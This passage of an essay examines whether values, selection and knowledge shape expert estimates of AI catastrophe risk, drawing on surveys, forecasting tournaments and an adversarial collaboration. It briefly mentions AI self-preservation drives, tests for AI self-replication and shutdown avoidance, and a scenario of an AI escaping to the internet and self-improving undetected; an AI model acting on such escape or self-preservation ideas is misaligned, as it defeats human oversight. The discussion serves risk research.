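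Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, replied in 1956 that scientists do not need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report the probability of a hypothesis and let other people decide what to do. He gave the example of a polio vaccine that might contain live virus. A doctor deciding whether to inoculate a child and a vet deciding whether to inoculate a monkey would face different consequences if they were wrong. A single verdict on the vaccine's safety could therefore not suit both, but they can use the same probability.

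Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 5% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 5%, and must have decided that the evidence for it was strong enough. Jeffrey disagreed, because having a degree of belief is different from accepting a claim about what that degree should be. Someone can be 60% confident of rain without first accepting a claim about the correct probability.

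### Jeffrey's reply and p(doom)

Asking experts for p(doom) and letting the public decide how much risk to accept follows Jeffrey's division of labour. This works well if the experts can estimate the probability without making further choices that depend on how bad an error would be, but for AI they often can't.

Suppose a forecaster thinks humanity has four safeguards against catastrophe and that each, considered alone, has a 50% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all four fail is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. But the failures may have a common cause, such as an AI system clever enough to defeat every safeguard. If each later safeguard has an 80% chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the chance is 0.5 × 0.8³, or about 26%. There have been no AI catastrophes to show which model is better, so the forecaster may choose the
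second because they worry more about false reassurance than a false alarm, or the first for the opposite reason.

Jeffrey's defenders would tell the forecaster to give each model a probability and average the models' estimates using those probabilities as weights. With equal weights, the average is about 16%. It falls to 10% if she gives the common-cause model a weight of 20%, and rises to 22% if she gives it 80%. Averaging narrows the range and removes the need to choose one model, but the answer still depends on weights for which she has little evidence. Her values need not affect those weights, and an ideal reasoner's values would not. But a real forecaster also has to decide which scenarios to include, whose opinions to trust and when to stop looking for mistakes. Each of these decisions is an action that could turn out badly, so Rudner's question applies again.

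In a 2000 paper, the philosopher Heather Douglas showed how such choices arise before a scientist reaches a conclusion. Her main example was research on whether dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals, cause cancer in laboratory animals. Researchers had to choose a level of statistical significance, which balances false alarms against missed dangers. Pathologists had to decide whether ambiguous patches on slides of rat liver were tumours, and different experts counted different numbers of tumours on the same slides. Others had to decide whether low doses were harmless or merely less harmful. Someone given only a final probability would not see these choices, even though they all affected it.

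AI researchers make similar choices when they decide whether a model's deception in a laboratory test counts as a warning sign or an artefact of the test. What they count as a catastrophe is also partly a value judgement, though a clear definition can largely solve that problem.

Douglas later distinguished two roles for values. They may help decide how much evidence is enough, but they may not serve as evidence themselves. On this view, a forecaster may demand stronger evidence before dismissing a deadly scenario than a harmless one, but she may not conclude that a scenario is unlikely because she would hate it to be true.

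Even the permitted role can cause trouble if the forecaster does not disclose it. Suppose her honest estimate is 5%, but she reports 10% to be on the safe side. The government has set its acceptance threshold at 8%, already low because extinction would be so terrible. It will refuse to go ahead, though it would have gone ahead with the honest estimate. The forecaster and the government have each allowed for the same loss, so caution has counted twice, just as K's enthusiasm did.

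A forecaster can best address this problem by following Jeffrey further than most people who publish a p(doom) do. She can report 6% if failures are independent, 26% if they have a common cause, and the weight she gives each assumption. A government can then substitute its own weights and apply its own threshold. This lets other people see some of the choices that most affected the result, though the earlier choices about what to study and which scenarios to model remain.

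### When the belief comes first

Values and probability estimates can also be correlated because beliefs about risk change values. Barron and colleagues note that a rational person's values may depend on her beliefs. Someone who learns that animals feel pain much as people do may come to want a world in which nobody eats them. Likewise, someone who becomes convinced that AI could kill everyone may begin to care more about caution and the distant future. She may leave her job for AI safety research and make friends who share her concern. If a survey later found that safety researchers value caution and give high estimates of risk, it would not show whether their values or their estimates came first.

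Career choice alone can create a strong correlation between working in AI safety and thinking the risk is high, even if nobody's values influence their estimate. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people with identical values, 200 happen to have read arguments that convinced them the risk is high. Half of those 200 go into AI safety, along with 2% of the other 800. The field then has 116 members, and 86% of them think the risk is high, compared with 11% of everyone else.

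People's work could also later influence their estimates of the risk. After ten years in the field, a safety researcher's income and reputation may depend on the danger being real, and a developer's may depend on it being manageable. Both could find it hard to change their minds, even if they chose their work because of an honest reading of the evidence.

The experiments on risks and benefits offer some evidence for this reverse direction. In the table above, reading that a technology's risks were high lowered its judged benefits by 1.01 points, while reading that its benefits were high lowered its judged risks by 0.62 points. So if people with a high p(doom) also expect little good from AI, fear of the risk may have lowered their opinion of the benefits. *A coherence-based approach to moral trade-offs* (Runagall-McNaull, Kashima and Laham, 2024) treats a moral judgement as the result of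 beliefs that influence one another. Participants began with similar views but revised both their beliefs and their attitudes to support the judgement they reached. In such a process, there may be no single answer to whether the belief or the value came first.

To separate the effect of values on probability estimates from the effect of estimates on values, researchers have to change one and measure the other, as in the capital punishment essays. They could give one group a moral argument about consent that contains no information about AI's danger and measure whether the group's p(doom) rises. They could give another group new technical evidence and measure whether its members come to care more about future generations. Failing that, they could question students before they choose a career and again some years later, to see whether those who go into AI safety already had unusual values,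 unusual estimates or both.

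## Whether values have shaped AI risk estimates

In laboratory experiments, psychologists have shifted people's beliefs about risk and harm by changing how they felt about a technology or what they thought was right. Nobody seems to have tried this with AI experts' estimates of the probability of catastrophe. There also seems to be no study that measures both values and probability estimates in the same AI experts, or that compares their estimates by politics or shareholdings. Most of the evidence comes from comparing groups of people who chose their own line of work, which makes it hard to separate the effect of values from other explanations.

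### Who goes into which job

Worried people may enter safety research while optimists build AI or invest in it, and this sorting alone could explain differences between professions.

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts how much they agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. The gap between safety researchers and academics is about 1.4 standard deviations, which is very large for a survey of this kind.

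The groups were tiny, however. Every average for the safety researchers is a multiple of one-seventh, so there were probably only seven of them, and the industry averages fit a group of fourteen. Most of the safety researchers came from one fellowship programme in Cambridge, which also funded the survey. The difference of 0.3 between industry and academia could easily be due to chance. The larger gap is probably real, but it may reflect values, knowledge, selection or the influence of colleagues.

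Field favours differences in knowledge as an explanation for disagreement about AI risk. Many respondents were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. Those who knew it better were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Causation may also run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety.

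Two of Field's questions come close to measuring values. One asked when people wanted artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists. Those who wanted it soon tended to agree that we can always turn off an AI that misbehaves (an average of 3.4), while those who never wanted it disagreed (1.8). But anyone who thinks AI is hard to turn off has a good reason to want AGI later, whatever their values. The other question asked whether some AI systems, now or in future, may have a welfare that we should care about. The answers correlated little with beliefs about risk. This is only weak evidence against a strong moral influence, since concern for AI systems may have little to do with views on consent or future generations.

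The much larger 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues found no sign that working in industry lowers estimates. Respondents in industry and academia both gave a median estimate of 5% for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. But people in industry were less likely to respond, and many of them may have had no financial stake in frontier AI. The median was 9% among respondents who had thought a lot about the question and 5% among those who had thought little about it. Grace and colleagues warn that people may think about a danger because it already worries them.

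The same survey found a larger difference by region. Researchers who earned their first degree in Asia gave a median of 10%, compared with 5% for those educated in Europe or North America. Culture could explain this, but so could differences in research fields, employers or how people read the question.

General optimism about AI also does not seem to determine everything people say about it. When Grace and colleagues asked respondents to divide 100% among possible long-run outcomes, 64% gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad ones. Of those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad, 48% still gave extremely bad ones at least a 5% chance. Their optimism might still have lowered their estimates, for example from 10% to 5%.

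The heads of AI companies don't fit the sorting explanation well. Growiec and Prettner point out that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have all mentioned risks of about 10–25%, well above the median researcher's 5%, while continuing to develop AI. If commercial interest lowers their estimates, it has not lowered them very far. They may also have reasons to give high figures, such as making their products sound powerful, and their public statements don't show which pressure is stronger.

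### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people to forecast dangers to humanity and try to change each other's minds. About half were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts over periods of up to two years. The rest were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other risks. They worked in teams from June to October and wrote out their reasons, with rewards for accuracy and persuasiveness. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these median forecasts:

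| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 5,000 people left alive | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| More than 10% of people die within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

The tournament's definition of extinction leaves out disempowerment, so these figures are not directly comparable with those from the researcher survey. But the tournament's AI experts and superforecasters answered the same questions, and the experts' estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters'.

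Four months of discussion hardly changed anyone's mind. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, consider this puzzling if participants were methodically weighing evidence. It is less puzzling if they looked for evidence that confirmed their views when events were unlikely to prove them wrong soon. The participants most convinced of the danger from AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. They also overestimated other people's long-range estimates of AI risk.

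Both findings are compatible with motivated reasoning, but both could have other explanations. A person who expects AI to become lethal only after it surpasses human abilities has no reason to make unusual forecasts about the next two years. People may also overestimate how many others share their strong opinions, whether or not those opinions are correct. The sceptics did not change their views much either, so the same suspicion applies to them.

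Selection also affected the tournament. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that has long treated AI as a leading danger. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One commenter suspected that experts who volunteer to spend months arguing about existential risk are unusually open to unorthodox ideas, and proposed giving all participants a personality test.

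The forecasts for other dangers help narrow down the explanations. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear war. Nuclear experts put the chance of extinction from nuclear war by 2100 at 0.55%, about seven times the superforecasters' 0.074%. Neither enthusiasm for AI nor shares in an AI company can explain this nuclear gap, which is proportionally nearly as large as the one over AI.

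Experts in any danger may have chosen to study it because they think it is serious. Or the groups may differ in temperament, or in how they handle very small probabilities. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, suggests in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that people may disagree about how fragile the world is. This would be a disagreement about facts rather than values, although an anxious person may find it easier to believe that the world is fragile.

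Participants who were best at predicting what others would forecast gave lower estimates. Among the AI experts, the top fifth gave a median of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for the whole group. The top fifth was only five people, and the scores measured knowledge of other people's opinions rather than knowledge of AI, so the difference may not mean that better judges of evidence worry less. Superforecasters also had an advantage in predicting one another, perhaps because they are a small community that often discusses forecasts.

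### Who was right about the next three years

By mid-2025, the organisers could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both groups had underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters had underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| Area of AI progress | Superforecasters | Experts |
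|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

If we treat each group as a single forecaster and the four outcomes as independent, the results favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But the outcomes were far from independent, because faster AI progress in general would raise all of them. Each result alone favours the experts by only between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. The results are evidence that the experts understood AI progress better, but they provide little evidence about whether the experts understood its dangers better.

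The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters' was $4.50 and the actual cost was $7.50. The experts also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air by more than the superforecasters did. So the experts may simply have expected faster technological progress in general, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology.

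Across all the scored questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change. The institute also found almost no correlation between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk, so we can't use the results to judge whose p(doom) to trust.

Much of the disagreement between superforecasters and AI experts seems to be about what AGI would do once it exists, though superforecasters might have given much higher risk estimates if they had foreseen how fast AI would improve. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that AGI, here meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, would exist by 2070. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters who answered then put extinction by 2100 at 1%, up from 0.225% for extinction caused by AI. The AI experts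 went from 2% to 6%. The assumption raised the superforecasters' estimate more than fourfold but left it at a sixth of the experts'. Assuming that AGI would arrive in the 2030s might raise it further.

Underestimating AI progress is not in itself a sign of bias. People who hoped for great benefits from AI and people eager to prove it dangerous would both be tempted to expect rapid progress, yet both groups underestimated it. Some forecasts have also been too high. Forecasters surveyed by Epoch AI, many of them with views common in the AI safety community, expected scores on one coding benchmark to reach about 90% by the end of 2025, but the best result was about 80%. Some had made the sensible argument that scores usually climb quickly once they start to rise, but it failed in this case.

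To find bias, we would need to know whether people's errors favour what they want to be true. For example, bias would lead someone attached to the idea that AI is dangerous to predict too many accidents, and someone attached to its benefits to predict too many cures. The tournament did not measure what participants wanted to be true.

### An audience at Harvard

At the Harvard event that Kestin and Soares studied in March 2026, Soares spoke for 13 minutes, then Kestin questioned him for about 35, raising common objections. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose by one answer category, but only 29 people raised their answers, while 6 lowered them and 54 did not change them.

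The change depended on how much people already knew:

| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers may have moved most because the arguments were new to them, which would be a reasonable response to evidence. They may also have been easier for a confident speaker to sway, or more anxious to agree with the people around them. No comparison group heard a different talk, so we can't separate these explanations. Audience members also became more confident, which Kestin and Soares take as a sign that they had genuinely changed their beliefs. But a persuasive speaker can make people more confident even when the arguments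 are unsound.

The audience's average seems to have depended more on who attended than on what they heard. Before the event, it was already 34 points above the average in the 2023 researcher survey, a gap more than five times as large as the change during the event. The different wording of the question probably explains part of that gap.

Field did include a comparison group. Each respondent read a randomly chosen text, either one of three warnings about AI or other technology or a magazine article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. People became slightly more concerned on average, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 for each text, so Field could easily have missed a modest effect. Neither experiment recorded people's values, so neither can show whether the people whose views changed already had values that favoured caution.

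### What an accusation of bias can show

Each side attributes the other's estimates to bias or self-interest. Critics of AI safety accuse worried researchers of ideology, or of seeking status by making their work sound essential to human survival. In *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a sceptic argues that experts who agree about the danger share the same cognitive biases, and that attention to extinction distracts from harms we can already observe. People worried about AI reply that anyone whose salary or shares depend on it will find reasons to call it safe. Field describes an online debate that has begun to turn tribal, with the two sides calling each other "doomers" and "accelerationists".

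A milder accusation is that the other side is uninformed. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, 55% of the researchers who answered the question thought people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. Field suggests that scepticism about these risks may come largely from unfamiliarity with safety research. Both explanations could be correct, but for different people.

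A motive can make someone's testimony less informative, but it cannot make the opposite conclusion more likely. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that a new AI system is dangerous. An impartial expert would warn you 80% of the time if the system were dangerous and 20% if it were safe, so her warning should raise your estimate to 31%. An expert whose career depends on the danger might warn you 95% of the time if the system were dangerous and 80% if it were safe. His warning should still raise your estimate, but only to about 12%.

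A warning can be stronger evidence when it comes from someone with a reason to reassure you. If a developer would warn you about a dangerous system 30% of the time and a safe one 5% of the time, a warning should raise your estimate that the system is dangerous from 10% to 40%. This is why high risk estimates from company heads carry some weight, unless the warnings also help them attract investors or influence regulation.

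These calculations treat the expert's opinion as the only new evidence. If the expert also gives an argument, others can check it without knowing the expert's motives. A safety researcher who wants to feel important may still have found a real flaw in a plan for controlling AI, and an investor may be right that the flaw is easy to fix.

### A study that could settle more

A better study would first measure participants' values, ideally several weeks before mentioning AI risk. Researchers would ask about consent, future generations, politics and new technology in general, and about participants' income and investments. The delay matters because answering moral questions can shift people's factual beliefs towards their moral views, as happened in an earlier experiment on migration and abortion.

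Participants should include AI developers, safety researchers, superforecasters and students who have not yet chosen a career. The commenter who proposed personality tests also suggested recruiting academics from unrelated fields, who would give up as much time but have no special connection to the subject. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* describes the Forecasting Research Institute's recurring survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. Adding questions about values to that survey would be cheaper than starting a new one.

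Next, everyone would forecast events that will be settled within a year or two, such as benchmark scores, serious accidents and new medical treatments. Half of them, chosen at random, would earn money for accuracy. If worried people predicted too many accidents and enthusiasts too many treatments, their errors would match their values. If payment reduced those errors, some people were probably answering out of loyalty rather than forecasting sincerely.

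Finally, participants would estimate the long-term risk from an AI system after reading that it had cured one disease. A random half would read that the disease killed a million people a year, and the others that it killed a hundred. Both groups would read that the cure took the same amount of work. Researchers could not vary the number of cures instead, because more cures would imply a more capable and perhaps more dangerous system. With this design, the benefits would differ enormously while the system's abilities stayed the same, so an impartial forecaster should give the same probability of catastrophe in both cases.

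The main explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Relation between values and estimates | Short-term errors | Effect of larger stated benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values distort estimates | Present even among students | Favour what people want to be true | Lower p(doom) |
| People choose jobs that fit their estimates | Weak among students, stronger between professions | Unrelated to values | None |
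| Some people know more about AI | Weak once researchers account for knowledge | Smaller among people who know more | None |

More than one explanation could be true, and a study of this kind could estimate how much each contributes. If answers varied as much as in the 2023 researcher survey, where the standard deviation was roughly 25 percentage points, the study would need about 1,100 people in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point effect of the stated benefits. By comparison, the 2022 tournament had about 30 AI experts. Asking each person for an estimate both before and after they read about the benefits would reduce the number needed, but participants might guess the study's purpose and try to keep their answers consistent.

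Even a clear result would not show how large the risk is. If larger benefits lowered the average estimate from 16% to 13%, the study would show that wishes affect forecasts, but both estimates could still be far too high or far too low. Short-term questions are also limited, because people may forecast carefully when they expect a score within a year but let their values guide them when the answer is decades away. Researchers would have to keep scoring the same people as their longer forecasts came due to test for that. The next large group of questions from the 2022 tournament comes due in 2030, but there is no record of what the forecasters valued when they answered.

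## What opposing experts disagree about

If values shape people's views on AI risk, they might show up in the arguments people give. Three studies have looked for where opposing views diverge. The Forecasting Research Institute had people on both sides debate for eight weeks, three business school researchers used language models to analyze hundreds of podcast interviews, and Field surveyed AI experts on what they believe about the technology. In all three, people seemed to disagree mainly about how AI will develop and behave, and much less about what is good or bad. But the studies mostly concerned how dangerous AI is, and people can disagree about a pause for different reasons.

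### Eight weeks of argument

Superforecasters and AI experts still disagreed widely about the risk of extinction after the institute's 2022 tournament. In April and May 2023, the institute tried to find out why through an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to identify what would settle the matter. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the project in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, and the journal *Risk Analysis* published a version in 2025.

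The project had 22 participants, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical. Nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters. The worried participants were all specialists, recommended by people in effective altruism and by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, while the typical worried participant spent 31.

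Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant human extinction, or a collapse that kept either the population below one million or the world's yearly output below $1 trillion for at least a million years. Over the eight weeks, the worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

Even this small movement was partly due to events outside the debate. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because politicians and the public had begun to take notice of AI risk after the release of GPT-4. These three may have thought AI was just as dangerous as before but expected a better response to it.

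Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the stalemate, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. It is also not unusual for opponents to keep their views. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations, about 34% reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and most of the rest said it was complicated. Those scholars could often test their theories by running a study together, but no study in 2023 could test whether AI would destroy civilisation by 2100.

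### Why the best crux closes so little

The participants' main task was to find cruxes that would be settled by 2030. One of the best was whether METR (then called ARC Evals), or a similar group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics said a real demonstration would persuade them, though theoretical arguments mostly had not. The worried group would be reassured if years of progress produced no such abilities. Yet for the median pair of opponents, learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between their estimates by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

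Simple arithmetic explains why a good crux may close so little of a gap. A consistent forecaster's estimate today is the average of the estimates she would hold after each possible answer, weighted by how likely she thinks each answer is. Suppose a worried forecaster puts the risk at 20%, a sceptic puts it at 1%, and both think there is an even chance that METR will find the dangerous abilities.

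| | Worried forecaster | Sceptic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 20% | 1% | 19 points |
| If METR finds the abilities | 25% | 1.8% | 23.2 points |
| If it does not | 15% | 0.2% | 14.8 points |

The two possible gaps average 19 points, the same as today's gap. Both people would learn something important from the answer, but they should not expect it to narrow their disagreement.

For the two forecasters to expect the gap between them to narrow, they must also disagree about what METR will find, so that the result surprises one more than the other. Suppose the worried forecaster thinks the finding is 70% likely and would move to 23% if METR reports it and 13% if it doesn't. The sceptic thinks it is 30% likely and would move to 2.4% or 0.4%. The gap would then be 20.6 points with the finding and 12.6 without it. If the true chance of the finding is one half, the average gap is 16.6 points,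 so most of the disagreement would remain.

Experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament often agreed about short-term developments, which leaves little room for surprises of this kind. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (2024) adds that there is probably no single question whose answer would bring people who disagree a lot much closer, because if there were one, they would already disagree less.

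The two groups also had different cruxes. The worried participants' best cruxes were mostly about alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power. Evidence that changed one group's views might therefore not change the other's. AI's near-term economic effects, though often argued about in public, were a weak crux.

One of the most informative questions for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because people trust their peers to notice new evidence. This trust could also make both groups slow to change their minds, if everyone waits for someone else to go first.

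### The next thousand years

Much of the disagreement was about timing. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work. But the worried group gave a median date of 2045 for AI displacing humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world, while the sceptics gave 2450. Some sceptics thought that AI would also need strong physical abilities to do great harm, and that a long tail of tasks would still require people. The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

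The two groups' estimates were much closer when they were asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of outcomes. These included extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in human well-being to below 4 on a ten-point scale. The worried group gave a 40% chance that AI would cause at least one of them, and the sceptics gave 30%.

The time span and the list of outcomes changed at the same time, so we cannot tell which change did more to bring the groups' estimates closer. If the sceptics had spread their 30% evenly over the thousand years, about 2.3% would fall before 2100, nearly twenty times the 0.12% they gave for an existential catastrophe by then. Most of their 30% must therefore come from later dangers or less severe outcomes.

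Experts who nearly agree about the risk from AI over the next thousand years can still disagree about a pause. A sceptic who expects the danger in the 2400s may think a pause now would not reduce it. He might still want to start preparing early if he takes an impersonal view, on which a catastrophe then would matter enormously. On a person-affecting view, he has little reason to care unless he expects people alive today to live that long.

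### Premises and roots

In *Why They Disagree*, a revised version of a 2025 paper, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied disagreements about AI without needing opponents who were willing to join an adversarial collaboration. They used nearly every episode of Lex Fridman's podcast from April 2018 to March 2026, most of them two or three hours long. Two language models summarised what each guest had said about AI's effects and broke it down into conclusions and supporting premises. A third model compared the results and produced the final version. The models sorted the premises into five types, shown here with examples from the guests.

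| Type of premise | What it states | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | What is or was the case | New technologies have always led to countermeasures |
| Forecast | What will happen | Superintelligence will emerge gradually |
| Causal | What leads to what | Good AI systems can be used to stop rogue ones |
| Definitional | What a term covers | True connection means being deeply seen and understood |
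| Evaluative | What is good or bad | Real human interaction is better than interaction with AI |

The models then paired every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one, leaving out pairs from the same speaker. In 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs, the two conclusions were inconsistent. For each of these, the models looked for the premises that clashed and classified each clash as root or derivative. A root disagreement does not depend on any other, and resolving it would also resolve the derivative disagreements that stem from it.

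One pair was Yampolskiy and Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the dangers are overstated. The models found seven disagreements between them, three of which were roots: whether AI will advance gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether good AI systems could contain rogue ones, and whether the history of countermeasures applies to a disaster that allows no second chance. The other four, such as whether people can add reliable safeguards step by step, all depend on the first root. Koçak and colleagues conclude that the dispute is not about values, since both men treat extinction as unacceptable.

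The next table shows the results for the debates about existential risk and AI's effect on human relationships. Much of the second debate is about AI companions. If people disagreed about each type of premise in proportion to how often they used it, the two columns for each debate would match.

| Type | Existential risk: premises | Existential risk: roots | Relationships: premises | Relationships: roots |
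|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 28.6% | 40.1% | 24.0% | 42.3% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% | 12.1% | 10.7% |
| Factual | 38.6% | 19.0% | 34.2% | 6.9% |
| Evaluative | 16.6% | 11.1% | 25.6% | 29.6% |
| Definitional | 5.5% | 4.0% | 4.1% | 10.4% |

On existential risk, guests talked a great deal about present and past facts but disagreed about them much less than one would expect. Two-thirds of the root disagreements were about causal claims or forecasts. Only 11.1% were about values, compared with 29.6% in the debate about relationships.

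Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the AI companion company Replika, reported that 80% of conversations with its chatbot made users feel better. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman objected to AI in relationships because he values real human contact more. He did not dispute Kuyda's figure, but the two appeared in different episodes and he may never have heard it. The debate about relationships also included only 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions. Disagreement over values and definitions was more common than expected from how often guests raised them, but the difference could be due to chance.

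### Trust in long arguments

The two groups in the adversarial collaboration also differed on questions beyond AI. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, which would make a sudden end to humanity unlikely. The worried group started from the observation that less intelligent species have often fared badly when a more intelligent one arrived, as when large mammals died out on most continents after humans reached them. This group was also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps.

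The sceptics have a good case for caution. If an argument has five independent steps and each is 80% likely to be right, the whole argument has only about a one-in-three chance of holding. The worried side can reply that several arguments lead to the same conclusion, and only one of them needs to be right.

A similar disagreement came up on the podcast. Andreessen dismissed arguments for existential risk as untestable speculation. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's co-author, described step by step how an AI system might find security flaws, reach the internet and improve itself undetected. Using models, Koçak and colleagues traced the disagreement to whether such arguments contain anything testable and whether the escape scenario contradicts itself.

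Field's survey may have found the same divide. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading machine learning conference, and about 10% responded. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% on AI safety. Field describes two clusters of opinion. People who see AI as a controllable tool tend to believe that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. People who see it as an uncontrollable agent tend to believe that advanced systems will develop drives for self-preservation and control. Field compares this with AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt's distinction between engineers, who reason from existing systems, and philosophers, who reason about the limits of very advanced ones.

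The clusters are looser than their names suggest. Field linked two beliefs if their correlation was at least 0.25, so one may explain as little as 6% of the variation in the other. In the survey, 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth therefore agreed with both statements, though Field puts the statements in opposite clusters. Both can be true, because a risk can be smaller than people say and still large enough to warrant concern.

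Field blames much of the scepticism on unfamiliarity with safety research. Only 21% of his respondents knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. Scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, was about as unfamiliar. Among those who knew it, 15% thought we could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others.

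Respondents who didn't know the term "instrumental convergence" may still have held the idea. About half of all respondents expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation, which is roughly what instrumental convergence predicts. The most worried respondents were also slightly less familiar with standard machine learning concepts, so a sceptical engineer could just as easily blame their worry on ignorance.

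### Whether values could have shown up

Field's respondents had few opportunities to disagree about values. He asked them to rate nine statements he based on common objections to AI safety in 42 earlier interviews with AI researchers. Most concern technology or how seriously to take the risk. Only one, on the welfare of AI systems, is directly about a moral question, and none is about how much risk would be worth taking or whose consent it would require.

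In the adversarial collaboration, the organisers settled one question of value when they defined existential catastrophe. Their definition excluded a future in which AI ruled over billions of comfortable but powerless people. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, commented on the institute's summary that he thinks extinction is perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes in general. He also found it unclear whether AI would have "displaced" humans if people were following the advice of AI systems that served their interests. People who disagree about that may expect the same future but have different ideas of what a good one looks like.

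Koçak and colleagues anticipate the objection that people often leave their values unstated. They first respond that the models fill in missing premises, and that speakers had only implied 42.5% of the evaluative premises in their data. This recovers only the values that a speaker's conclusion depends on. Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can guarantee permanent control of superintelligence, and the models completed his argument by adding the premise that no complex software has ever stayed free of bugs indefinitely. His argument does not need a premise about how much risk he would accept in return for a cure for ageing, so there was no reason for the models to add one. He and LeCun could both call extinction unacceptable even if one would accept a 1% chance of it and the other only 0.001%.

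Human checks would probably not have caught such an omission. Two doctoral students accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but they checked the arguments against the models' summaries rather than the full interviews. The summaries included a guest's ethical beliefs only if the guest had used them to support a view on AI.

The second defence is that unstated values had two months to surface in the adversarial collaboration, which also found disagreements about causes and forecasts rather than morals. But the organisers recruited people for their different risk estimates and asked them to look for questions that would change those estimates, so the project could have missed disagreements about values in much the same way. Rosenberg and colleagues also leave open how much people's beliefs come from explicit arguments, worldviews they find hard to put into words, or other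 influences such as motivated reasoning. They suspect that the groups differed in personality too. The sceptics spent longer on each question and met more deadlines, which may mean they were more conscientious, and some early reviewers guessed that the worried group was more open to new experiences.

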